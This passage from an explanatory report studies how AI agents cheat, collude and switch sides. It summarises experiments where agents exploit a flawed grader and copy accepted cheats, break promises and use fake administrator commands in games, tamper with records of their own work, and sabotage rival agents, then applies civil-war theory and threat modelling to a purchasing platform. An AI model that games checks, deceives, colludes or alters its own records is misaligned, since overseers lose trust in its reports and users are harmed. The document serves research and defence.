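| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Dismissed the rule and cheated |
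| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Reported or resisted the cheating |
| Unaware | 62% | Worked on honest proofs until no problems were left |

The converts had seen other agents cheat without consequence, and one reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Every false proof also left fewer problems for the honest agents, because each problem was permanently locked to the first agent that submitted a proof. Another convert, watching the problems disappear, wrote that it needed to "accelerate my cheating speed now". Example and a better offer both encouraged these agents to switch, since cheating looked safer than before and waiting looked worse.

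The agents that changed sides began working for credit instead of the real proofs the researchers wanted, but they didn't join another principal. The percentages understate how tempting the trick was, because most agents never noticed it. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated, including five of the 29 that had at first refused. More of those 29 might have changed their minds if the problems had lasted longer than 27 minutes.

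One whistleblower, Prover-beta, audited the library and told three other agents that the proofs contained no mathematics. Another, Prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test and declined to exploit it. It then warned the others on the public board, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Other agents organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems.

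Complaining, quitting and boycotting did not change the outcome. The agents thought their complaints were going to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. The grader kept accepting false proofs, the library kept publishing them, and no agent could withdraw a proof or unlock a problem. Agents that quit or joined a boycott may have helped the cheaters by leaving them fewer competitors.

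The researchers argue that a better grader would not have been enough, because agents search for flaws faster and more persistently than people repair them. They compare the library to a shared resource such as a fishery, and draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work to argue that the users of such a resource need rules, graduated penalties and a say in making those rules. They also point out that the channels that spread the exploit let other agents discover it, so closing them would have ended the audit too.

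The same behaviour appeared in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely. But all the agents saw both the cheating and the shrinking supply of problems, so the case study can't separate their effects.

### What an example does without a race

Vaid (2026) tested agents without the race in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments gave each of 20,111 agents a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

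Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated if the record included a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent if it contained only honest work. In a comparison of three models, one example of cheating was usually enough to lead agents to cheat.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
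|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44 percent cheating rate with no example is probably due to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another of Vaid's experiments, adding only that sentence raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 to 30 out of 68.

In Granovetter's terms, most GPT-4.1 agents have a threshold of 1 and about one in eleven has a threshold of 0. If agents decide independently, a team of ten has a 39 percent chance of having no agent that will cheat first. In the other 61 percent of teams, at least one agent cheats, and nearly all the others follow if the system accepts the first cheat. An operator who tested only a few such teams could see only honest ones.

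Vaid then tested what other agents could do about it. With one cheater in the record and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. The cheater's working code was enough to lead agents to cheat, and a chat message from the cheater recommending its method did not increase cheating: 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it.

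Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, 20 percent of agents still cheated after one warning when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when it was marked "accepted". This may help explain why DeepMind's whistleblowers had so little effect. The library contained only proofs the grader had accepted, so every cheat in it was approved before anyone could object.

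Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. According to Vaid, cheating spreads because an accepted cheat works as a kind of permission, and because any cheat, accepted or not, shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code always fails. A public list of rejected false invoices might similarly teach the platform's sellers how to fake them.

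The cheating habit did not always last. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. Replacing an agent therefore worked fairly well at reducing cheating here, but in Cahyono's experiments, newcomers often learned to collude again when their partner kept its memories and the rewards continued.

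Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where each agent saw only the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and none of the work was labelled. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a single example doesn't always start a cascade.

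Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that another agent's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Agents from several developers on one platform would therefore have different thresholds for copying a cheat, and perhaps no example would lead some of them to cheat. Vaid warns against ranking models on this evidence, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

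### Permission, real and forged

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) found that another agent's example had no effect in a similar setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had to repair software without changing a contradictory test. Some agents read that another agent had altered the test and escaped any penalty, while others read that someone had blocked the change as a violation. No agent altered the test in any of the 104 episodes.

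A forged message from the principal, giving permission to alter the test, had slightly more effect than a bad example. Agents altered the test in 3 of 52 episodes. Two of these involved Sol with a full set of editing tools, and one involved Gemini, which undid its change on the next turn. Fable refused every time, because a claim it couldn't verify didn't override its standing instructions. With at most seven episodes for each combination of model and setting, three cases are too few to show how much more dangerous a forged message is than a bad example.

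Sol copied accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments, so differences between models can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Vaid's agents saw working code and often a label approving it, while Zhang's read a two-sentence report. Zhang also told some agents in their prompts that another agent's behaviour is not permission, but agents who weren't told this didn't follow the example either.

Real instructions deserve as much attention as forged ones, because an agent is supposed to change course when its principal does. A company that runs twenty buying agents can turn them all against a former partner with one message. A mobile adversary model with a steady rate of corruption doesn't describe such a sudden switch, and neither does a model of a gradual cascade. Because agents must follow real changes of instruction, an operator can't protect against forgery by making them ignore new orders.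 The agents need some way to check who sent each order.

### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Games offer the most direct tests of whether agents abandon an ally for something better. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a zero-sum game in which players still need allies but private agreements aren't binding.

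In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. To measure betrayal, they had one model find the promises in a player's messages and another check them against the player's next moves, in eight games for each of four models. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi K2.

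| Promise | Share broken, across the four models |
|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10–30% |
| To defend or not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's units | 66–76% |

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often got support orders wrong. Promises to act were also easier to break by accident than promises to do nothing, which may explain much of the difference in the table.

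Alliances weakened as players grew stronger. Nearly all the models rated other players as more hostile when they themselves held more supply centres, even though those players' opinions of them stayed closer to neutral. Kimi K2 invaded a weaker player that had met all its demands, but against OpenAI's o3, which was stronger, it gave up a defensible city. After its defeat, it gave the winner information about a third player.

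In another test, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change that. An attempt succeeded if a player came to see Turkey as anything better than an enemy, whether or not the player then acted on it. Fake administrator commands succeeded in 31 percent of attempts and lies in 11 percent, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. The same small model, Mistral Small, played all of Turkey's opponents. Persistence can also work outside games. In Raghav (2026), *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, an agent that kept asking a colleague for a secret obtained it in 66 of 152 episodes with one model and 146 of 238 with another.

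Duffy and colleagues told their players to achieve "world domination" and to expand aggressively. More forceful wording raised one small model's wins from 3 to 9 in 10 games, so the players' conduct depended heavily on their instructions. The betrayal rates show that models will drop commitments when their principal wants conquest, but they don't indicate how often a purchasing agent told to buy steel and keep its suppliers would do the same. For such an agent, the shift in attitude as a player gains power is more worth checking, because nobody told the models to think worse of their allies as they gained power. However, a player who wants to conquer everyone has good reason to think worse of them.

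### So Long Sucker and public promises

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. A player can't win without betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a report on experiments from early 2026, describes 146 games between language models and 605 in which one person played against three models.

In the longest games between models, Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the time. It often offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank", then declared the bank closed and kept the chips. When four copies of Gemini 3 Flash played each other, none mentioned a bank. They took turns, and each won about a quarter of the games.

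People won 535 of their 605 games (88.4 percent), where equal players would each win 25 percent. Gemini won 3.7 percent of its games against people. The report attributes the models' losses to fighting among the models. When a model captured a pile, it chose another model as its target 86 percent of the time. That is more than the roughly 67 percent expected by chance, since two of each model's three opponents were models, but weak play may explain as many of the losses as the fighting does.

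People who were losing might also have quit, which would inflate the human win rate. The report found that the human player had been eliminated in only 0.7 percent of 2,900 unfinished games. That doesn't fully rule out the problem, because nobody had been eliminated in 98 percent of those games, and a person can be losing well before being eliminated.

The rules of this game require betrayal, so a model's betrayals in it are no evidence that it would betray anyone elsewhere. Gemini's change of behaviour is more informative, because the rules were the same against its own copies as against other models. In a test, the operator of the purchasing platform might see a selling agent share orders fairly with its own copies but learn little about how it would treat a weaker rival.

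*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simpler games to examine who gains when an agent breaks its word. The agent read every player's public announcement, including its own, then chose its real action in private. Across nine models and six games, agents broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29 percent for a small Qwen model to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

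In one game, three players each have 5 tokens. The game multiplies whatever they put into a common pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If all three keep a promise to put in everything, each ends up with 7.5. If only one player breaks the promise and puts in nothing, that player ends up with 10, the other two get 5 each, and the group's total falls from 22.5 to 20. In another game, one volunteer is enough to prevent a loss for everyone. If two players have promised to volunteer, one of them can back out and gain without hurting anybody.

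The models broke their promises in 72.9 percent of the cases where they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and in 38.4 percent of the cases where they could gain at the group's expense. The overall figure of 56.6 percent combines the two, so it makes the models look more treacherous than they were.

The experimenters wrote the promises, limited each game to a single round, and instructed the agent to maximise its payout. An agent that broke its word was following its principal's instructions and had no reputation to lose. The study had no comparison group without that instruction, so its results can't establish how an agent would treat a promise it had made itself to a supplier it expected to meet again. Such instructions can have large but uneven effects. In Zeng and Rudzicz's collusion experiments, removing a similar one made GPT-4.1 far less willing to accept one secret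 tool but not the other.

In most of the broken promises that Shi and colleagues examined, the model's written reasoning didn't show that it knew it was breaking a promise. They conclude that the models were mostly pursuing the payout without reflection. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed that it was breaking its promise and not written that down. Either way, an auditor searching the platform's logs for a plan to deceive would have missed most of these cases.

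## Comparing AI agents with parties to human wars

Armed groups also change sides, and political scientists have data on hundreds of them. If AI agents behaved like armed groups, threat modelers could use findings from that data instead of waiting years for similar evidence about agents. But the findings depend on assumptions about the parties, such as that they want to survive and remember who betrayed them, and these assumptions don't always hold for AI agents.

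### Threats, allies and promises

In 1985 the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which isn't always the most powerful one. He judged a threat by a state's strength, its distance, its ability to attack and its apparent intentions. This helps explain why more states allied with the United States than with the weaker Soviet Union during the Cold War. Very weak states may instead side with the threatening state to protect themselves.

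Glenn Snyder had written a year earlier that states fear their allies might abandon them when they need help or drag them into a war they don't want. Easing one fear tends to increase the other, because a firm promise of support reassures an ally but also frees it to take risks.

James Fearon asked in 1995 why rivals fight when fighting destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it.

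Suppose two rivals compete for an income of 1 a year over ten years. A war now would cost each side 0.5, and the winner would take all the income. The stronger side would win with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to it and 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the weaker side. Splitting the income 60–40 every year is worth 6 to the stronger side and 4 to the weaker, so both prefer the split.

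Now suppose the stronger side's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 after the first year. It could then get 0.9 × 9 − 0.5 = 7.6 by fighting, so it will accept no less, and the weaker side can keep at most 1.4 of the remaining 9. Even if the weaker side received all of the first year's income, its total would be only 2.4, less than the 3.5 it could expect from fighting at once. Both sides would still be better off with the 60–40 split, but the stronger one can't bind itself to honour the deal once it has the power to demand more.

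### The smallest coalition that can win

*Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (Christia, 2012) applies the commitment problem to allies. Each armed group wants to join a coalition just strong enough to win, because every extra partner takes a share of the power afterwards. It also fears winning as the weaker partner, because no outside authority can stop the stronger one from turning on it.

Suppose groups W, X, Y and Z have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10. A coalition needs more than half of the total strength to win, and its members share the spoils in proportion to their strength. The smallest winning coalitions are W with Y, and X with Y and Z, each with a strength of 60. Y gets a third of the spoils in either. If Y wins with W, it then faces a partner twice as strong, but if it wins with X and Z, Y and Z together can match X. The theory therefore predicts that Y will join X and Z.

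The platform's sellers abandoned their pacts over the hospital contract because a rival offered more. Y might turn down even a larger offer from W, because W could take it back after the war.

Christia tested the theory on 53 multiparty civil wars after two years of field research in Afghanistan and Bosnia, according to MIT News. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of the wars and at least three times in 27. In the average war, 46 percent of the original groups split or had a faction seize control. Language, religion and ethnicity hardly change during a war, so Christia argues that they can't explain these changes. Leaders choose allies for their strength and then find a shared identity to justify the choice. In Afghanistan, the Hazara leader Abdul Ali Mazari fought the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar before allying with him.

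These counts are good evidence that identity doesn't fix alliances in place. They are weaker evidence that groups seek the smallest winning coalition, since other motives could also produce frequent changes.

Reviewers raised further objections in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013). Costantino Pischedda points out that a smaller coalition usually takes longer to win, so it suffers more losses and has more chances to be defeated. A group might therefore sensibly stay in a coalition larger than it needs. He also cites Bosnia, one of Christia's main cases, where Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994 even though the Serbs were the strongest party.

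Christia replies that the weaker partner in an alliance can be destroyed after the alliance wins, which may be worse for it than a longer war. She explains Bosnia by arguing that regional balances of power mattered more than the national one. This second argument is less convincing, because an analyst who can choose the level afterwards can make the theory fit almost any alliance. She agrees that when each level applies needs more research.

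### Rewards, local feuds and ideology

Seymour (2014), in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, concludes from Sudan that groups in weak states defect for material gain or for military help in local struggles. A possible example from Sudan's current war is a commander who left the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces for the army in April 2026 and received a vehicle and an amnesty, according to The New Arab's *Loot, land, and loyalty* (2026). ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* reports that he and a second defector belong to a clan that is part of the force's core constituency, so shared origins didn't keep them loyal.

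Rivalry within a movement can also push a group to side with the government. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, calls this "fratricidal flipping". He developed the idea from the case of Sunni insurgents in Iraq and examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. If it applies to agents at all, colluding agents that are attacked by their own partners may be the most willing to help an auditor.

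Otto (2018), in *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, separates a group's willingness to switch sides from its capacity to do so. A commander may have good reason to switch but lead fighters who won't follow. Otto expects more switching when the state is weak and when many other groups are on the same side.

The sharpest disagreement with Christia concerns ideology. In *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022) studied 665 pairs of rebel groups that fought the same government at the same time between 1946 and 2015. Pairs that shared a Marxist or Islamist ideology were more likely to ally, and tended to form public, named alliances. Sharing an ethnic group had a smaller and less reliable effect and led only to informal cooperation.

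Balcells and colleagues explain the difference by what a group gains from destroying its rival. Groups that share an ideology or ethnicity have similar aims, which makes it easier for them to agree. But a rebel group can fairly easily take over the supporters of a defeated rival from the same ethnic group, so each has a reason to attack the other. For example, two Eritrean groups cooperated in the late 1970s, but in 1980 the stronger one crushed the weaker and took control of the rebellion.

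Both sides may be partly right, because they measured different things. Christia counted alliance changes over a whole war, including those involving the government. Balcells and colleagues looked only at rebels fighting the same government and asked which pairs were allied in a given year. Ideology could make some partnerships more likely while shifts in power determine when they end.

### What the theories need and what agents have

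The table compares armed groups with AI agents. "Measured" means someone has observed the point in agents, and "reasoned" means it follows from theory or from how agents work.

| Assumption about armed groups | Where it matters | What agents have | Effect on alliances | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stake in their own survival | Christia's weaker partners | Often only their principals have one | Less fear of betrayal, but less to lose by cheating | Agents' self-sacrifice measured, effect reasoned |
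| Costly fighting | Fearon's bargains | Conflict is often cheap for the agent | Less stable | Reasoned |
| A lasting identity | Any promise about the future | Operators can copy, reset or reassign them | Less stable | Impersonation measured, effect reasoned |
| Memory and reputation | Punishing a traitor later | Depends on what the operator stores | More stable when memory lasts | Measured for collusion |
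| Slow recruitment | Gradual shifts in power | New copies within minutes | Less stable | Fast growth measured, effect reasoned |
| Followers who may refuse | Otto's capacity to switch | One order can redirect every copy | Fewer splits, larger switches | Reasoned |
| Private intentions | Bluffing before a war | Records that somebody may be able to read | More stable if allies can check them | Reasoned |
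| No outside enforcer | The commitment problem | Courts and platform rules for lawful deals | Lawful alliances more stable | Reasoned |

### Survival and the cost of conflict

In Christia's account, weaker partners leave an alliance because a strong ally might destroy them. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack showed no such concern for themselves. Simon describes one that set up a monitoring script for its peers even though it would be gone before the results came in. A group of such agents should hold together better than rebels who each fear a purge. But threatening to expel an agent won't make it keep a bargain if it doesn't care about being shut down.

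Principals do have a stake. If S1's firm would go bankrupt in a price war with S2's, S1 may act like one of Christia's weaker partners because its instructions reflect that danger. As long as the agents act on their firms' behalf, the firms resemble armed groups more closely than the agents do, so analysts should apply the theory to the firms first.

When two sides would lose less by fighting, they have less room for a deal. In the ten-year example, war is worth 9 to the two sides together and peace is worth 10. The difference of 1 is their combined loss from fighting, and it lets them disagree somewhat about who would win and still reach a deal. If each side's loss from fighting were only 0.05, the difference would be 0.1. If the stronger side then overrated its chance of winning even slightly, at 62 percent instead of 60, no split would satisfy both.

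Agents can often fight with little effort or harm to themselves. In Anthropic's migration test, locking a rival out took a few commands, and the people who needed a working backend bore most of the damage. Nobody has tested whether agents fight less when fighting takes more effort or harms them more, so this effect remains theoretical.

### Identity, memory and reputation

A promise is worth little if the party that made it can disappear. Simon recounts that after one of the Hugging Face agents accidentally impersonated another, about 19 agents posted public keys for checking signatures. The agents sent several hundred signed messages but didn't always check the signatures.

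A valid signature shows that the sender holds the key, but not that it still has the memories or instructions it had when it made a promise. If B1's company resets B1 every night, a private pact between B1 and S1 may not last past the next reset, while a contract between their companies is unaffected. Resets therefore weaken deals between agents more than deals between their principals.

Cahyono showed, by wiping agents' memories, that memory can keep collusion going after the rewards stop. An operator can therefore control how long agents' alliances last by wiping their memories, which no government can do to rebels. But the agents also forget useful things, such as which supplier delivers late.

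Anthropic tested whether agents can learn whom to distrust. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports, but the researchers never warned the listener. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

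Newer models can therefore spot an unreliable source within one task. A reputation has to outlast the task and reach agents that weren't there, so somebody has to store it. The purchasing platform stores reputations as ratings, which B1 has been inflating for S1.

### Recruits and followers

Armed groups need time to find, train and equip fighters, but a company that can pay for the computing power can start more copies of an agent in minutes. This speed matters because both Fearon and Christia expect trouble when the balance of power shifts.

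Suppose Z, the smallest of the four groups above, raises its strength from 10 to 30 by adding copies. The total strength is now 120, so a coalition needs more than 60 to win. W and Y still have 60 between them, so their pact can no longer win, although neither of them got weaker. An operator can prevent some of these shifts by limiting each firm to one selling agent, if it can recognise copies posing as new firms.

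Human leaders also have to persuade their followers. In 2004 the rebel commander Karuna Amman broke away from Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers and sided with the government. Zachariah Mampilly, who was in the area at the time, recalls that many eastern Tamils stayed with the Tigers and that the two sides killed each other in large numbers. A survey of former fighters in Colombia, *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015), found that those who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall, but more likely to leave or change sides if their group departed from its ideology.

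A company's buying agents won't stay with an old partner out of loyalty when new orders arrive. These agents are less likely to split than Karuna's group was, but they may all switch sides at once. Training may limit what a company can order its agents to do, much as ideology limits a rebel leader, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to collude depended on the offer's wording.

Groups that agents form themselves are a different case. Simon notes that leadership among the Hugging Face agents was real but fragile, and that there was no evidence the coordinator could enforce its orders. Otto's question about capacity applies to such groups much as it does to rebels.

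Copies of one model may also resemble rebels from the same ethnic group, since the copies tend to act alike and share weaknesses. If Balcells and colleagues' reasoning applies to AI, agents that share a model but have different principals could be both easy partners and easy targets, though no experiment has tested this.

### Readable records and outside enforcers

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side hides its strength and resolve and has reason to bluff. Agents' records could reduce this problem. The firms behind S1 and B1 could agree to show each other their agents' instructions, which is more than most human allies can offer.

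In theory, programs that can read each other's code can even solve the commitment problem. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two such programs can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If a player rewrites its program to cheat, the code no longer matches and the other program defects.

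This solution doesn't work well for language models, because their behavior depends on later messages as well as on their code. B1's company could show S1's firm one set of instructions and replace them an hour later. Records can also be false. According to Simon, at least a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face incident expressed interest in altering the records of their own work, and investigators found successful changes in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. Records are therefore better evidence if the agent can't write to them.

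An outside enforcer may matter more than any of this. Muslims and Croats in Bosnia stopped fighting each other in 1994 after intense pressure from the United States. Popovic (2017) argues in *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors* that rebel groups are more likely to ally when they share a state sponsor, which may demand that they cooperate. A principal that runs several AI agents can also demand cooperation, and can shut down an agent that refuses.

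Firms that don't share an owner can still rely on courts and the platform's rules. If S2's firm breaks a delivery contract, B1's company can sue, so the commitment problem is much milder for lawful alliances between agents than for rebels. But no court will enforce a price-fixing pact, so the three sellers are in roughly the position of Christia's armed groups. Civil-war research should be a better guide to collusion than to ordinary trade.

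### Clashes without an enemy

Theories of war begin with parties that know they are rivals, but AI agents may fight without a quarrel. In Walt's terms, the agents in Anthropic's migration test misjudged one another's intentions, mistaking conflicting instructions for a hostile threat.

A security team can make the same mistake. If it treats the Rust agent as an attacker and removes it, the Go and TypeScript agents will keep fighting. The remedy is for the three users to agree on a language. The sabotage was still harmful, and the team may have to stop it before finding the cause, but the cause determines what to fix afterwards.

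Words such as "alliance" and "betrayal" can mislead in a similar way. *Who Joins and Who Fights?* cautions that rebel groups attacking the same government may be competing to look the most committed rather than coordinating. Two selling agents that both cut off B2 might have a pact, or each might have noticed that B2 pays late. "Side-switching" also suggests that B1 made a decision, when it may only have read a catalogue.

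### The dispute over human comparisons

Anthropic's researchers doubt that what makes human coordination work will carry over to agents. People developed norms, reputations and courts over thousands of years that penalise lies and reward useful dissent. Agents' training data describes all of this, but agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and no court to appeal to. Explaining a task to another agent takes about as much work as doing it, which changes when it makes sense to hold a meeting or to specialise. Anthropic wants developers to create environments that put social pressure on agents, and to redesign shared systems for actors that can copy themselves.

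Simon uses research on disasters to argue for comparing AI agents with humans. When people lose their usual means of communication, they gather on whatever channel is left and make up rules for using it. Similarly, when a moderator of the German wiki began deleting pages by OpenAI's agents in alphabetical order, the agents created backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". Simon compares this with the 2013 siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, when people on Twitter first used several hashtags and then settled on one.

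The resemblance is real, but it was easy to find because Simon started from behaviour that investigators had already picked out and looked for matching concepts in the disaster literature. Some matches are uneven, since the published accounts describe a hierarchy and acts of self-sacrifice only in the Hugging Face incident. Both groups of agents also came from one developer, so shared training could explain what they had in common. Simon acknowledges these limits and leaves open whether the agents inherited a human pattern or developed a similar one in another way.

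A comparison is more useful if it helps predict something. Simon proposes that agents organise themselves when they share a pressing task. Moltbook, a social network for agents, has no such task. One large study found that most agents there never returned to their own discussions, although other researchers saw currencies and forms of government emerge. But a shared task isn't enough. In more than 1,600 runs of Silo-Bench, a test in which each agent holds part of the information, the agents talked a great deal but still failed to combine what they knew. Groups of 50 or more agents solved none of the hardest tasks.

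These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic doubts that agents will match the results of human institutions, while Simon argues that researchers can learn from human studies what to look for. Anthropic uses human research in that way too, noting that its agents overlooked facts known to only one member of a group, just as human groups do. A security team can likewise treat disaster research as a warning that isolated agents may improvise a communication channel, without assuming that they will correct false rumours as well as people sometimes do. The team has much less reason to borrow numbers, because the average of one alliance change every three years in the wars Christia studied is no basis for estimating how often selling agents will change partners.

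### Shared resources as a rival comparison

Elinor Ostrom studied why some groups that share a limited resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, manage not to ruin it. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) sets out her eight principles, which include clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions and a say in the rules for those affected. They also include monitoring, penalties in proportion to the offence and an accessible way to settle disputes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes such principles as ways to bring individual and collective interests closer together.

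Google DeepMind's researchers drew on Elinor Ostrom's work after false proofs spread through their agents' shared library. The Indian Express reports that they also advise giving agents monitored communication channels that the agents will want to use, because agents with no legitimate way to communicate tend to set up hidden ones. Treating the agents as parties to a war would instead favour finding the hostile ones and cutting them off.

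DeepMind's case study shows why such rules might help, but it didn't test them. The comparison with a fishery is also inexact. The unsolved problems ran out as agents claimed them, as fish do, but any number of agents could read the same proof in the library. False entries still made the library less useful. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents' shared memory from a natural resource. It proposes rules for who may add to the shared memory, what evidence they need and how to record disagreement. DeepMind's library had only one such rule, that the grader had to accept the proof.

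Ostrom's principles depend on some of the same features of the parties as theories of war do. A limit on who may use a resource does little if one agent can appear under a hundred names. Graduated penalties require an offender who will still be there for the next penalty, and an agent that its company has reset won't remember the first. The platform's operator would do better to penalize the firms, which keep their identities and have money to lose.

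Self-government can also harm people outside the group. Suppose the three sellers agree to limit their sales, watch one another's prices, and punish a first discount lightly and a second one heavily. They would be running a cartel that follows several of Ostrom's principles. Her approach suits honest payment and the survival of the platform, where all seven principals benefit if everyone shows restraint. But buyers are better off when the sellers can't agree on rules about prices.

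## Building and testing a threat model with changing alliances

On the purchasing platform, the cooperation that keeps payments honest could also support a price cartel. The operator therefore needs to know which groups of agents could do harm together, what might bring them together and how to prevent it. It can work this out in six steps:

1. List the principals, their agents, and the models, servers and authority behind each agent.
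2. Name the harms to prevent.
3. Find the smallest sets of agents that could cause each harm.
4. Estimate what could bring each set together.
5. Choose controls.
6. Decide which events require a review.

Published checklists can suggest harms to consider, but they leave gaps. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The best framework, from OWASP, scored 65.3 percent. No framework covered most of the threats in any of the nine threat categories, so that score seems to include much partial credit.

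### What the agents share

Suppose the operator has tightened its payment rules since the earlier examples. P may now pay a seller only after the delivery company signs a receipt, so a false confirmation from a buyer's agent is no longer enough. A rechecks every payment and can stop it before the bank sends the money.

| Agent | Acts for | Model | Servers | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Two rival sellers | Model 1 | Each firm's own | Set its own prices, send invoices |
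| S3 | A third rival seller | Model 2 | The firm's own | Set its own prices, send invoices |
| B1, B2 | Two unconnected buyers | Model 1 | Each company's own | Place orders, confirm deliveries |
| P | The platform's operator | Model 3 | A hosting company's | Release money against a seller's invoice |
| A | An audit firm | Model 1 | The same hosting company's | Read all records, stop any payment |

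The operator knows which model P uses but has to ask the other firms which models they use. It may need to make an honest answer a condition of joining.

### From 127 sets to four

A dangerous coalition is a set of agents that can cause a named harm together, but not if any one of them is removed. The operator names two harms, price-fixing and payment for goods that never arrived.

For a false payment to succeed, a seller has to send the invoice, P has to release the money without a receipt, and A has to let the payment through. That gives three dangerous coalitions: {S1, P, A}, {S2, P, A} and {S3, P, A}. Price-fixing needs all three sellers, as long as each of them has enough stock to take the orders when the other two raise their prices. The fourth dangerous coalition is therefore {S1, S2, S3}.

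The seven agents can form 127 non-empty sets, of which 40 could cause at least one of the two harms. Among these, 28 include P, A and at least one seller, 16 include all three sellers, and 4 meet both conditions (28 + 16 − 4 = 40). Each of the 40 contains at least one of the four dangerous coalitions, so controls that stop those four stop all 40.

P and A each belong to three of the four coalitions, and each seller belongs to two. Keeping P and A from failing together blocks the three false-payment coalitions. It doesn't block the fourth, a price-fixing coalition, which includes neither of them and needs its own control.

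The list depends on the platform's rules. Without the receipt rule, any seller and any buyer's agent could together fake a delivery, which would add six pairs. The operator couldn't have found the list by testing agents one at a time. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safe agents don't always form a safe system, using two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair.

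### Searching a larger platform

A group of twenty agents has 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and each extra agent roughly doubles that number. A computer can go through a million subsets, but only if somebody has specified what each one can do.

It is quicker to start from a harm and ask which agents are authorized to take each action it requires. Suppose the twenty agents are ten sellers, six buyers, two settlement agents and two auditors. A false payment needs one seller, one settlement agent and one auditor, which gives 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 sets to consider. If each settlement agent can pay only the five sellers in its own region, and each region has its own auditor, only 10 sets remain.

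Limits on communication can shorten the list further when a harm requires agents to pool information. Suppose any three of twenty agents could reveal a sealed bid by combining their shares. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, but if the agents can exchange messages only within four separate groups of five, just 40 of those sets can combine their shares.

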